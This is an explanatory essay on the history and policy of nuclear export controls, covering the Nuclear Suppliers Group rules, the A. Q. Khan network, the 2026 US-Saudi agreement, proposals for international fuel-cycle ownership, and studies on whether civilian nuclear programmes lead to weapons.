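To reach consensus, the suppliers left full-scope safeguards out of their first guidelines. Such safeguards require a buyer to accept inspections on all its nuclear material, not only on what it imports. Canada wanted them, but France refused because it regarded them as part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had not signed. A state could therefore buy an inspected reactor while running an uninspected plutonium plant.

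The guidelines extended controls to technology and required buyers to rule out any nuclear explosive device, which closed the gap India had used. On enrichment and reprocessing, suppliers promised only to exercise "restraint". The United States, the Soviet Union, France, Japan and others sent the IAEA matching letters, and it published the text in February 1978 as INFCIRC/254, *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export*.

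Nobody defined restraint, so a government could sell a plant after long deliberation and still claim to have exercised it. Suppliers that did sell were to encourage the buyer to accept a plant with supplier or multinational involvement instead of a purely national one. The IAEA's *INFCIRC/254/Rev.6/Part 1* (2003) has essentially the same provision and still gives no test for which buyers to refuse.

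### Reprocessing and enrichment deals in the 1970s

According to the State Department's *U.S. Embassy Paris telegram 28641*, French officials told an American delegation in November 1974 that they were negotiating the sale of reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea and were demanding IAEA safeguards on both. The new suppliers' group left existing deals of this kind to bilateral talks, so the outcome depended mostly on pressure from Washington.

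The pressure led South Korea to give up the French reprocessing plant in early 1976. American officials suspected that President Park Chung-hee's government wanted a bomb, and *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976* (Burr, 2017) documents their campaign to stop it. Washington needed Canadian and French help, according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. South Korea was open to pressure because it wanted a Canadian reactor and American loans, and relied on American troops for its defence.

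Pakistan had less to lose and, after India's test, more reason to persist. Its prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, signed a contract with France in 1976 and rejected an American offer of combat aircraft in exchange for dropping it. France backed out in 1978, but by most accounts its engineers had already handed over nearly all the drawings. The French withdrawal obstructed only one of Pakistan's routes to a bomb, because by then it was also building an enrichment plant.

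West Germany's June 1975 agreement with Brazil, which was outside the NPT, was much larger. It covered up to eight power reactors and plants for enrichment and reprocessing. American officials tried to get it cancelled but failed. Yet the agreement produced only one finished reactor, which started up in 2000. The enrichment method, which blew uranium gas through curved nozzles, never reached commercial use. Brazil's navy developed centrifuges separately, in a secret programme that the government revealed in 1987.

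Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, compares these three cases with American efforts in Iran in the 1970s and finds a mixed record, which he blames on Washington's habit of letting other interests override non-proliferation. He also finds that a government's decision about making fuel usually depends less on American diplomacy than on deeper trends. The Brazilian case supports him, because neither American objections nor German help seems to have decided the result. George Vest, the State Department official who worked on the guidelines, had already judged that they closed many loopholes but could not prevent "indigenous" development.

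Suppliers showed more restraint in practice over these years, though the wording stayed vague. France announced in December 1976 that it would sign no more contracts to export reprocessing plants, and West Germany followed in 1977.

### Khan's purchases and the rules of 1992

Pakistan built its enrichment plant from centrifuge designs brought home in late 1975 by A. Q. Khan, who had worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch engineering firm that served Urenco. Khan also brought the names of the companies that made the parts. No supplier would have sold Pakistan a whole plant, so its agents bought components: high-strength steel, vacuum valves, and the electrical converters that drive the centrifuge motors at high speed. Many of these goods had ordinary industrial uses and were not on the trigger list, so European firms could often sell them legally.

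The Nuclear Suppliers Group stopped meeting in 1978 because its members still disagreed about full-scope safeguards, so American diplomats had to ask governments one at a time to block shipments to Pakistan. The members agreed on tougher rules only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the extent of Iraq's secret programme became clear.

In 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, seventeen years after Canada had argued for them. Members also adopted a second set of guidelines, the *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology*, which cover goods that both factories and weapons programmes need, such as precision machine tools. Under these guidelines, a government weighs whether the stated use is plausible for that buyer and whether the goods would end up in an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

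The full-scope rule exempts contracts signed by 3 April 1992 or, for states that adopted the guidelines later, contracts signed before they adopted them. China joined the group in 2004 and has relied on this exemption to defend further reactor sales to Pakistan, which does not accept full-scope safeguards.

### Khan's sales

From the late 1980s Khan and his associates used their contacts to sell as well as buy. Their customers included Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya ordered parts for thousands of centrifuges and received drawings of a bomb. A Malaysian factory made many of the parts, and a trading company in Dubai handled the shipping. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a ship to Italy and found centrifuge components bound for Libya on board. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

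Once Khan had the designs, an ordinary precision workshop could make many of the components. Supplier states had designed their controls assuming that only a few advanced industrial countries could provide the technology. Malaysia did not belong to the NSG, and managers of the factory there said they had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. In April 2004 the UN Security Council responded with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have export controls.

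The network's record also shows that the controls caused delays. Pakistan needed about a decade to go from stolen drawings to weapons-grade uranium, and Libya never assembled its purchases into a working plant. These delays were valuable to governments trying to keep latency low, though a determined buyer with competent engineers could eventually succeed despite the controls.

### From the 2004 proposal to the 2011 criteria

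A week after Khan's confession, President George W. Bush proposed that NSG members refuse to sell enrichment or reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have a full-scale, working plant. States that gave up these technologies would get reliable access to reactor fuel at a reasonable price.

Suppliers could have applied a ban on transfers to states without existing plants without judging any state's intentions. But it would have permanently divided the NPT's non-nuclear-weapon states by whether they had already built plants. Japan and the Netherlands would have remained eligible, while a latecomer with a perfect inspection record could never have qualified. Canada, which exports uranium and might later want to enrich it before export, was among the NSG members that objected. The G8 group of industrial powers agreed to pause new transfers for a year, then renewed the pause while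 the NSG debated the ban. Changing the NSG's guidelines requires unanimity, and the United States eventually accepted a list of criteria instead.

Members adopted the criteria in June 2011. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), suppliers should not authorise a transfer of enrichment or reprocessing technology unless the recipient meets at least these six:

1. It belongs to the NPT and fully complies with it.
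2. It is not the subject of an IAEA report of a serious safeguards breach, or of unmet demands from the agency's board to restore confidence in its programme.
3. It follows the NSG guidelines and has told the Security Council that it has effective export controls.
4. It has an agreement with the supplier that rules out explosive use, guarantees permanent safeguards and controls re-export.
5. It has agreed with the supplier on standards for guarding the plant.
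6. It has committed itself to IAEA safety standards and the accepted safety conventions.

The first criterion excludes India, whose government complained that the group was taking back part of what it had granted in 2008. The second excluded Iran at the time, but a state can become eligible again if the IAEA's board or the Security Council decides that its programme is peaceful.

Members argued hardest over conditions outside the list. Most wanted to require an Additional Protocol, which Brazil and Argentina had refused to sign. The compromise accepts other suitable safeguards "pending this", including a regional arrangement approved by the IAEA's board, wording that describes the two countries' joint inspectorate. Both countries still rely on that exception fifteen years later.

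Turkey and South Africa, among others, resisted an earlier draft that would have had suppliers consider a sale's effect on regional stability. A government in the Middle East could have met every requirement within its control and still failed that test because of its neighbours. The final text drops the test and lets each supplier consider "any relevant factors" at its own discretion. The change probably makes little practical difference, since a supplier can still refuse a sale if it thinks the region is too dangerous.

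Some members also disliked the "black box" rule, under which a recipient can operate an imported enrichment plant but not learn how to copy it. Members kept the rule for technologies proven on a significant scale by the end of 2008. Suppliers should also seek a binding promise that the plant will not enrich beyond 20 percent. That limit offers less protection than it may seem to, because reaching 20 percent takes most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb.

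### India's exemption

The full-scope rule of 1992 shut India out of most nuclear trade because it had weapons facilities closed to inspectors. The Bush administration wanted to end this isolation, and in September 2008 it persuaded the NSG to exempt India from the rule. India had pledged to separate its civilian and military reactors, put the civilian ones under safeguards, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, and sign an Additional Protocol. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand pressed for stricter terms, including an automatic end to trade if India tested again. They gave way after India's foreign minister publicly restated the moratorium. The exemption left enrichment and reprocessing exports under the restraint provisions, so the 2011 criteria affected India.

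Supporters of the exemption argued that it would bring more reactors under inspection. Critics answered that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for weapons. The Arms Control Association (2026) notes that critics consider India's Additional Protocol weaker than the standard one, and that no American company has sold India a reactor since the agreement.

India's exemption did more harm to the peaceful-use bargain than to the controls on sensitive technology. It gave India access to nuclear trade while letting it keep its weapons, although non-nuclear-weapon states had renounced the bomb partly to get that access. In 1995, the NPT's parties had also called for full-scope safeguards as a condition of new supply.

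### What the United Arab Emirates gave up

The United States adds its own conditions through 123 agreements, named after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that requires them. A partner country must normally accept nine conditions, including permanent safeguards on American exports. A non-nuclear-weapon state may also have to return the goods if it explodes a nuclear device or violates its IAEA agreement. The partner needs American consent to enrich or reprocess material obtained or produced under the agreement. The nine conditions do not prevent it from enriching its own uranium in a plant built without American help.

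In its 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment and reprocessing, a commitment that American officials began calling the "gold standard". The country now runs four South Korean-built power reactors on imported fuel, which is good evidence that a country can have a substantial nuclear industry without enrichment or reprocessing plants. In *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, Menton (2026) writes that only two of the 26 U.S. agreements in force, those with the Emirates and Taiwan, meet the standard. The Emirates also secured a clause that permits revision if the United States gives a neighbour better terms.

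### The Saudi agreement

Saudi Arabia refused the Emirati terms for more than a decade, and the agreement it signed with the United States in July 2026 does not renounce enrichment or reprocessing. It requires a two-year joint study of enrichment, after which the two governments may agree in writing to go ahead. A plant using American technology could enrich to 5 percent, or to as much as 20 percent after a further study. The agreement does not oblige the United States to supply enrichment technology. If the United States did so, the Arms Control Association says, it would be the first American transfer of enrichment or reprocessing technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state.

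Energy Secretary Chris Wright has said there is no near-term reason for enrichment in a country with no reactors, and Menton finds it hard to imagine the study concluding otherwise. She therefore thinks the study may only postpone the question. According to press reports, one possible outcome is an American-run black box plant, but if the study goes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another supplier after ten years. Details may be in two side letters that the administration has classified.

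The agreement is hard to reconcile with the NSG criteria that Washington itself promoted. Saudi Arabia has no Additional Protocol, and the substitute inspections apply only to sites involved in cooperation with the United States. The criteria's phrase "pending this" implies that a protocol will eventually follow, and Saudi Arabia has refused one, though American officials could argue that the substitute inspections qualify under that phrase because the IAEA's board has to approve them. In its own published assessment, the administration also concedes that Saudi Arabia lacks the comprehensive export controls required by the third criterion. The NSG guidelines are not binding, but going ahead anyway would make it harder to hold Russia or China to them.

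Secretary of State Marco Rubio argues that the agreement keeps Saudi Arabia from building its programme with those two countries. Both could sell it reactors, but the argument is weaker as a defence of the enrichment clause, because neither has shown much interest in exporting enrichment technology and Russia prefers to sell fuel along with its reactors. The Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) cites an American intelligence assessment from September that Saudi Arabia has not ruled out developing nuclear weapons.

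On 4 December 2026 the Senate was about to vote on a resolution to block the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement. The agreement would take effect after 14 December unless both chambers passed the resolution, which President Donald Trump could veto, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026). Trump has also insisted that Saudi Arabia first recognise Israel, but the agreement does not include that condition. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicts that the agreement will come into force but warns that the Democrats, who won both chambers in November, could obstruct it from January. If the agreement takes effect, the Emirates could invoke the revision clause in their own agreement. South Korea is already negotiating over enrichment.

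### Whether restraint breaks Article IV

The developing countries that call these restrictions a breach of Article IV also object to how they were made, because a small group of exporters wrote the rules and the countries most affected had no vote. The objecting countries also argue that a treaty right means little if every government able to help them exercise it has agreed to refuse.

Suppliers reply that they also have to honour Articles I and III. They acknowledged the complaint in the 2011 criteria, which require them to apply the special terms for enrichment exports consistently with Article IV. Those terms "may not abrogate the rights" of states that meet the criteria. Elsewhere in the guidelines, suppliers commit to helping other countries buy fuel on the international market.

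The treaty's drafting history supports the suppliers' position that they have no duty to sell, but the words "without discrimination" leave them more open to challenge. The guidelines let partners in an existing enrichment company share design and manufacturing secrets among themselves, while a newcomer gets a sealed plant without access to those secrets. Still, any NPT member can meet most of the six criteria through its own conduct, which was impossible under the 2004 proposal. A state that meets the criteria is eligible to buy, but a supplier can still refuse the sale.

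## Proposals to put the fuel cycle under international ownership

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules govern which countries may buy an enrichment or reprocessing plant. An older idea was to stop any single country from owning one. Five consultants to the US State Department wrote the first detailed proposal in early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. One of them was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bombs. Their proposal is usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, the official who oversaw it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the group.

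### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, began by looking for an inspection system that could enforce a ban on nuclear weapons while countries ran their own nuclear industries, but unanimously concluded that inspection alone could not do it. Peaceful and military production share most of their steps, so inspectors would have to watch every step for a change of purpose. The report cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for one enrichment plant of the kind then in use. These inspectors would have to check individuals as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists worked.

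The consultants doubted that capable people would work for an agency that only policed others, and they expected such an agency to fall behind the technology and miss new ways of cheating. They worried most about rivalry. If every country could make bomb material and had only promised not to use it, each would suspect the others, and that suspicion would be a reason to cheat.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would carry out all the "dangerous" activities itself. These were mining and refining uranium, enriching it, making and separating plutonium, and research on nuclear explosives. Countries could carry out "safe" activities under licence, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine and running small research reactors. The report rejected a total monopoly because its disadvantages might make international control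 impossible to achieve.

This division would have made violations much easier to recognise. An inspector at a national uranium mine has to find out where the ore is going, but if only the authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is a violation whatever its purpose. The same would apply to an enrichment plant. The consultants were proposing the kind of ban for the fuel cycle that the NPT later placed on nuclear explosives, one that applies whatever the owner intends.

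The distinction between safe and dangerous activities was least secure for power reactors. Barnard and colleagues wanted to let countries run reactors on "denatured" fuel, meaning uranium-235 or plutonium mixed with another isotope that makes it harder to use in a bomb. They estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. They also calculated that the authority would have to generate about one kilowatt in its own dangerous reactors for every kilowatt from the safe ones, and so about half of the world's nuclear power.

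Critics soon questioned how much protection denaturing gave. In April 1946 the State Department released a statement by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, who said that denaturing could not provide adequate safety by itself. In some cases it would only make a weapon less effective, and a country that already had a suitable separation plant could undo it within months. The later dispute over reactor-grade plutonium concerns the same question. If the US Department of Energy is right that this material can be used in weapons, some reactors on the safe list should have been classed as dangerous.

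### Spreading the plants

The authority could not have defended its plants against the countries that hosted them, and the consultants thought a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. They relied instead on spreading the plants and stockpiles among the major powers. A government that seized those on its territory would gain no immediate advantage, because its rivals could do the same. The seizure would also be an unmistakable warning. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the country would then need a year or more to produce enough weapons to influence a war.

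That year of warning depended on the authority keeping its stocks small and unsuitable for immediate use in bombs. With separated plutonium on hand, a well-prepared government could make its first bomb parts in weeks. The plan would also have put dangerous plants in countries that had none, which would have evened out latency among the major powers and raised it in most of them. That would have made it hard to decide where to put the plants, since strategy had to come before the local need for electricity.

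The NPT adopted the system the consultants had rejected, in which countries own their nuclear plants, promise not to build weapons, and accept inspections. Its record suggests that the consultants underestimated inspection. The IAEA detected North Korea's false declaration in 1992, and its accounting for nuclear material works reasonably well at enrichment plants. But the consultants were right that inspectors cannot make a national plant harmless. An international authority that owned every legal plant would still have had to search for secret ones, and the consultants expected it to need permission for some searches, perhaps from an international court.

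### The Baruch Plan

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. In his speech of 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the authority and the division between dangerous and safe activities. He allowed "managerial control" as an alternative to ownership and added fixed punishments for countries that broke the rules, for example by seizing one of the authority's plants. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Baruch thought this essential because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

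The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, starting with a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported the proposal in a telegram to Washington. The American order would have required the Soviet Union to open its uranium deposits to foreigners while the United States still had bombs, while the Soviet order would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check whether others were building bombs.

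The veto clause attracted the most attention. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called it "unrealistic", and Gromyko was still objecting to it when the UN's atomic energy commission voted on 30 December. The commission adopted its report, which included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the New York Herald Tribune story reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, calls it a dead letter by early 1947.

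A milder veto clause would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which is based on documents from Stalin's files, a scientific adviser warned in October 1946 that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. The next month, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. But he had begun a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Gromyko also thought Stalin understood that Truman would keep American atomic weapons.

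### The fuel cycle evaluation of 1977–80

After India's test in 1974, governments returned to the idea on a smaller scale. Pellaud (2005), in *Which Way Forward For Multilateral Approaches?*, lists four international studies from the following years, on regional fuel-cycle centres, the fuel cycle as a whole, international plutonium storage, and assurances of supply. The most ambitious was the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, which President Jimmy Carter started in 1977, soon after the United States turned against civilian reprocessing. He hoped other governments would come to share his doubts about plutonium fuel.

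More than sixty countries took part in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, which ended in 1980 without condemning reprocessing. Its eight working groups found no technical change that would make a fuel cycle safe from misuse, and put more weight on safeguards and institutions such as multinational plants. Countries that wanted to reprocess could therefore cite the evaluation in their support. Parallel talks on plutonium storage failed because governments could not agree on when a country could withdraw its plutonium.

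### The IAEA's five approaches

By the early 2000s the Khan network and Iran's enrichment programme had revived the subject. Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, traces the debate largely to the perceived risk that more countries would acquire these technologies. In 2004 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, appointed an expert group with Pellaud as its chairman. The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005) contains its five suggestions, which go from the least change to the most:

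1. Strengthen the existing market with long-term contracts, fuel leasing and commercial fuel banks.
2. Add international guarantees of supply, with the IAEA perhaps running a fuel bank.
3. Encourage countries to convert national plants to multinational ones voluntarily.
4. Build new plants under joint ownership or management, especially regional ones.
5. If nuclear power expands greatly, develop a fuel cycle with stronger multilateral arrangements by region or continent.

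None of the five was compulsory. The group considered a rule that would confine enrichment and reprocessing to multinational plants, and concluded that it would change the scope of Article IV and therefore the NPT's "bargain". Non-nuclear-weapon states would probably accept such a rule only if it bound every country, including those with nuclear weapons, and only after further disarmament. The experts disagreed about whether even voluntary multilateral arrangements were desirable.

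Fuel leasing would also deal with the plutonium in used fuel, because the supplier would take the fuel back or send it to a third country. But it is difficult to find a country willing to accept foreign nuclear waste. The experts thought the arrangement would be pointless without a firm guarantee that the used fuel would be removed.

### Ownership, technology and supply

International arrangements differ in whether they limit a country's ownership of a plant or its knowledge of how to build one. A country can share ownership of a plant and still learn how to build one, or own a plant outright without being able to copy it.

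| Arrangement | Who owns the plant | Who has the technology | Who gets the fuel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 1946 plan | An international authority | The authority | Countries that lease it |
| Urenco | British, Dutch and German shareholders | The three partner countries | Customers worldwide |
| Eurodif | Shareholders from several countries | France | The partners, in proportion to investment |
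| Sealed centrifuges | The buyer or a joint company | The supplier | The plant's customers |
| IAEA fuel bank | No plant involved | Existing enrichment companies | Eligible countries cut off by suppliers |

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up Urenco in the early 1970s mainly to share costs, but also partly because an enrichment plant on German soil was politically sensitive. The first German-owned capacity was placed in the Netherlands with an international staff. The IAEA experts considered Urenco proof that a multinational company could work, and thought its mixed staff and government oversight would make it very hard for one partner to take over a plant. By then, however, A. Q. Khan had taken Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan. Joint ownership makes a seizure harder, but it also gives people from more countries access to the technology.

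Eurodif avoided this problem by enriching uranium only in France and keeping the sensitive parts of the process under French control. Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran invested in the plant and were to receive fuel in return. This arrangement was a stronger barrier to proliferation than Urenco because the foreign partners had no plant of their own and did not know how to build one. But it was a weaker business. Italy had taken 23 percent of the output, could not use it all and still had to pay for it. As partners cut their commitments, the French share grew and the company became less multinational.

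In a "black box" plant, the kind that the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines call for, the supplier makes the sealed centrifuges, installs them and replaces them when they fail. Urenco's technology reached France and the United States on similar terms, but both already had nuclear weapons, so neither case tested whether the arrangement can prevent proliferation. The arrangement would protect better against copying of the centrifuges than against seizure of the plant. A good centrifuge can run for years without repair, and a host government that expelled the supplier's staff could try to rearrange the piping and enrich uranium to a higher level.

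### The reserves at Angarsk and in Kazakhstan

The fuel guarantees went furthest in practice, probably because they required the least from everyone involved. In 2007 Russia opened an international enrichment centre at Angarsk in Siberia, in which Kazakhstan, Armenia and Ukraine took minority shares. The partners could buy enrichment services but had no access to Russian centrifuge technology. Russia also set aside 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium there at its own expense, enough for about two full loads of a large reactor. It completed the reserve by the end of 2010 and committed to releasing fuel from it at the IAEA's request.

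The IAEA owns the second reserve, at a metallurgical plant in the Kazakh city of Oskemen. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if governments gave another $100 million. The United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Norway did so. Deliveries in October and December 2019 brought the stock to its planned 90 tonnes. At 4.5 percent enrichment, this would be enough starting material for more than 130 bombs, but Kazakhstan has no plant to enrich it further.

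A country may buy from this bank if a political dispute or other exceptional event has cut off its supply and it can't get fuel elsewhere. It must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a clean recent record with the IAEA, and it pays the market price in advance. It does not have to give up enrichment. The expert group had expected countries receiving supply guarantees to promise not to enrich, at least for the length of the contract, but many developing countries opposed any such condition. Even without that condition, Brazil, Argentina and South Africa were among the six abstentions when the IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010.

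Neither reserve is known to have supplied a customer. This is weak evidence of failure, since both exist for emergencies and might reassure buyers without being used. But such emergencies are rare, and a buyer with many suppliers has little need for a reserve. The IAEA experts described a Finnish power station that in two years had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies.

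### Why countries with enrichment ambitions declined

A country that distrusts its suppliers has some reason to distrust a fuel bank too. The Kazakh bank holds uranium as a chemical compound, not as finished fuel rods, so a country would still need a fabricator willing to make rods for its reactor. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so shipments also have to leave through Russia or China. The bank's 90 tonnes would last the Emirates' four large reactors less than a year.

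Iran cites its experience with Eurodif. It lent France about a billion dollars for the project in the 1970s and never received enriched uranium from it. The IAEA experts attribute this to Iran's shrinking nuclear programme and note that Iran got most of its investment back. Their explanation is accurate for the first years after the 1979 revolution, when the new government cancelled its reactors. But Iran later asked for the uranium and France refused, so Iran's complaint has some basis, though it had also stopped paying.

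Countries also want their own plants for reasons other than securing fuel for power stations. The experts' list includes prestige, industrial spin-offs and the hope of selling enrichment abroad. Some governments refuse on principle to give up a right that Japan and Germany still exercise, even if they have no plans to use it themselves. Brazil's navy wants submarine fuel, which a reserve for power stations would not supply.

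Guaranteed fuel doesn't replace the plant for a hedging government, because the plant shortens the path to a bomb. A better fuel offer could win over a country that only wants cheap and reliable electricity, but a hedger would need to be offered something besides fuel. The expert group recognised that non-nuclear inducements such as trade benefits and security guarantees might be vital. A refusal doesn't prove that a country is hedging, since it could also refuse out of pride or because of a bad experience with a supplier.

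### The consortium proposed for Iran

Negotiators had discussed joint enrichment with Iran before. In 2005 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad offered foreign companies a share in enrichment on Iranian soil. Russia proposed a joint company that would enrich uranium for Iran in Russia. Each side rejected the other's location, and negotiators disagreed about location again twenty years later.

In the spring of 2025, during talks mediated by Oman, the United States and Iran discussed a regional consortium that might include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. According to press accounts, the American proposal of late May would have let Iran enrich at a low level for a limited time while the partners built a shared plant. Iran would have built no new enrichment plants of its own, stopped developing new centrifuges, dismantled important facilities for processing uranium, and eventually ended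 national enrichment. Sanctions relief would have depended on its compliance. President Donald Trump said publicly that he would allow no enrichment, which made even the temporary allowance uncertain.

Iranian officials said they would consider a consortium if its plant was in Iran and the consortium did not replace Iran's own enrichment. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the American proposal on 4 June, and Israel attacked Iran nine days later.

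The two versions would have affected latency very differently. Under the American one, Iran would have kept its knowledge of centrifuges but lost its working plants, and rebuilding them would have taken time and risked discovery. Under the Iranian one, Gulf engineers might have noticed misuse sooner than visiting inspectors, but Iran could have expelled the engineers and kept running machines it already knew how to build. Because Iran had that knowledge, sealed centrifuges would also have made little difference. A shared plant could also have taught Saudi engineers a technology their country wants.

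Iranian officials again raised the idea of a regional consortium in talks with the United States in February 2026. They also raised the possibility of exporting or diluting their most highly enriched uranium. In return, they wanted sanctions relief and recognition of Iran's right to enrich. The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of that month, before the talks had produced an agreement.

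## What studies find about civilian programmes and latency

Governments that restrict nuclear exports assume that civilian technology makes weapons more likely. Political scientists have tested this assumption by comparing countries that received such technology with countries that did not. They have also tested whether a state becomes safer by getting close to a bomb, a belief behind much nuclear hedging.

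### Whether civilian help leads to weapons programmes

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor had this effect, and Fuhrmann concluded that no assistance is "proliferation-proof". The usual explanation is that trained people and working equipment make a later weapons programme cheaper, so a government that feels threatened is more tempted to begin one.

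Two other studies looked at narrower kinds of help. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that recipients of what he calls sensitive assistance, such as help with enrichment, reprocessing or bomb design, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) found a similar link for aid related to the fuel cycle from the IAEA's technical cooperation programme.

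Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, asked about power stations instead and found no clear link.

| Study | What it counts | Link with nuclear weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fuhrmann | Civilian cooperation agreements of all kinds | Positive, stronger under threat |
| Kroenig | Help with enrichment, reprocessing or bomb design | Positive |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA aid related to the fuel cycle | Positive |
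| Miller | Power reactors running or under construction | None that is statistically clear |

Miller lists 28 countries that built or inherited power reactors and did not pursue nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2009. Ten countries pursued weapons while they had an energy programme, but only five of them started the energy programme first. Argentina was the only one with a reactor already running, and scholars doubt that it ever wanted a bomb.

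Miller recorded whether each country had a power reactor in each year from 1954 to 2000, and whether it started a weapons programme the following year. Countries with a working reactor started programmes at a rate of 0.17 percent a year, against 0.25 percent for countries without one. When he also counted reactors under construction, the rate was 0.51 percent for countries with a reactor working or under construction and 0.20 percent for the rest.

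Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which could make a weapons programme easier. After Miller allowed for income and industrial capacity, the odds of starting a programme were about 1.4 times as high in countries with a reactor running or under construction. At a base rate of 0.2 percent a year, that would raise the chance of starting one over twenty years from about 4 percent to 5.5 percent. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Nuclear energy was associated with a lower risk in seven of his nine main models, but he could not distinguish the effect from zero in any of the nine.

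These results depend on very few events. Miller's percentages are based on 15 new weapons programmes in about 6,200 country-years, and only one of the 15 began in a country with a working reactor. If one more of them had begun in such a country, the rates would have been 0.34 percent with a reactor and 0.23 percent without. By the usual statistical standard, one event in 592 country-years is compatible with a true rate between almost zero and about 0.9 percent, which is nearly four times the rate in countries without reactors.

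Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited power, but argues that a large effect should have produced large positive estimates, even if uncertain, and most of his were small and negative. This is a reasonable argument against the view that power stations usually lead to bombs, but it doesn't rule out a moderate increase in a small risk. His evidence therefore supports the claim in his title, that energy programmes *rarely* lead to weapons, more strongly than the claim that they make no difference.

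Miller had even fewer cases for the next step, from a weapons programme to a weapon. Four of the nine countries with energy programmes built one, as did three of the eight without. North Korea is hard to classify because an international consortium started building a power reactor there in 2002 and stopped a year later. Miller counts it among the countries without an energy programme. Moving it to the other group would change the comparison to five of ten against two of seven. With other scholars' lists of weapons programmes, the advantage of having an energy programme almost disappears or reverses.

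### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies classify countries. Miller notes that 24 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. These include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, all of which pursued nuclear weapons according to the data Miller uses. Fuhrmann counts the 24 as countries that received civilian help, while Miller counts them as countries without an energy programme. The same five cases could therefore support both conclusions, depending on when each country signed its agreements.

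Both could be right, because training and research reactors may raise the risk while a large power industry brings restraints that offset it. One restraint Miller describes is that a power programme attracts foreign intelligence agencies and usually inspectors, so other governments are more likely to notice weapons work. The other is that it depends on foreign trade. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power stations but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A government that loses its fuel supply may have to shut down part of its electricity system, whereas losing a training agreement does little harm.

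Miller tested the first restraint using 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries' weapons programmes. When a country had a nuclear energy programme, analysts underestimated its weapons programme in 15 percent of assessments and overestimated it in 48 percent. When it had none, they underestimated in 52 percent and overestimated in 15 percent. They were right about a third of the time in both groups. Energy programmes seem to have made analysts more suspicious without making them much more accurate, though suspicion may be enough to bring pressure. The sample may be skewed, since governments choose which assessments to release.

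In 1983 the CIA could not identify a weapons programme in Iraq. It judged that an Iraqi bomb by the 1990s would depend critically on getting a reactor from abroad, preferably a power reactor. Iraq instead pursued enrichment in secret.

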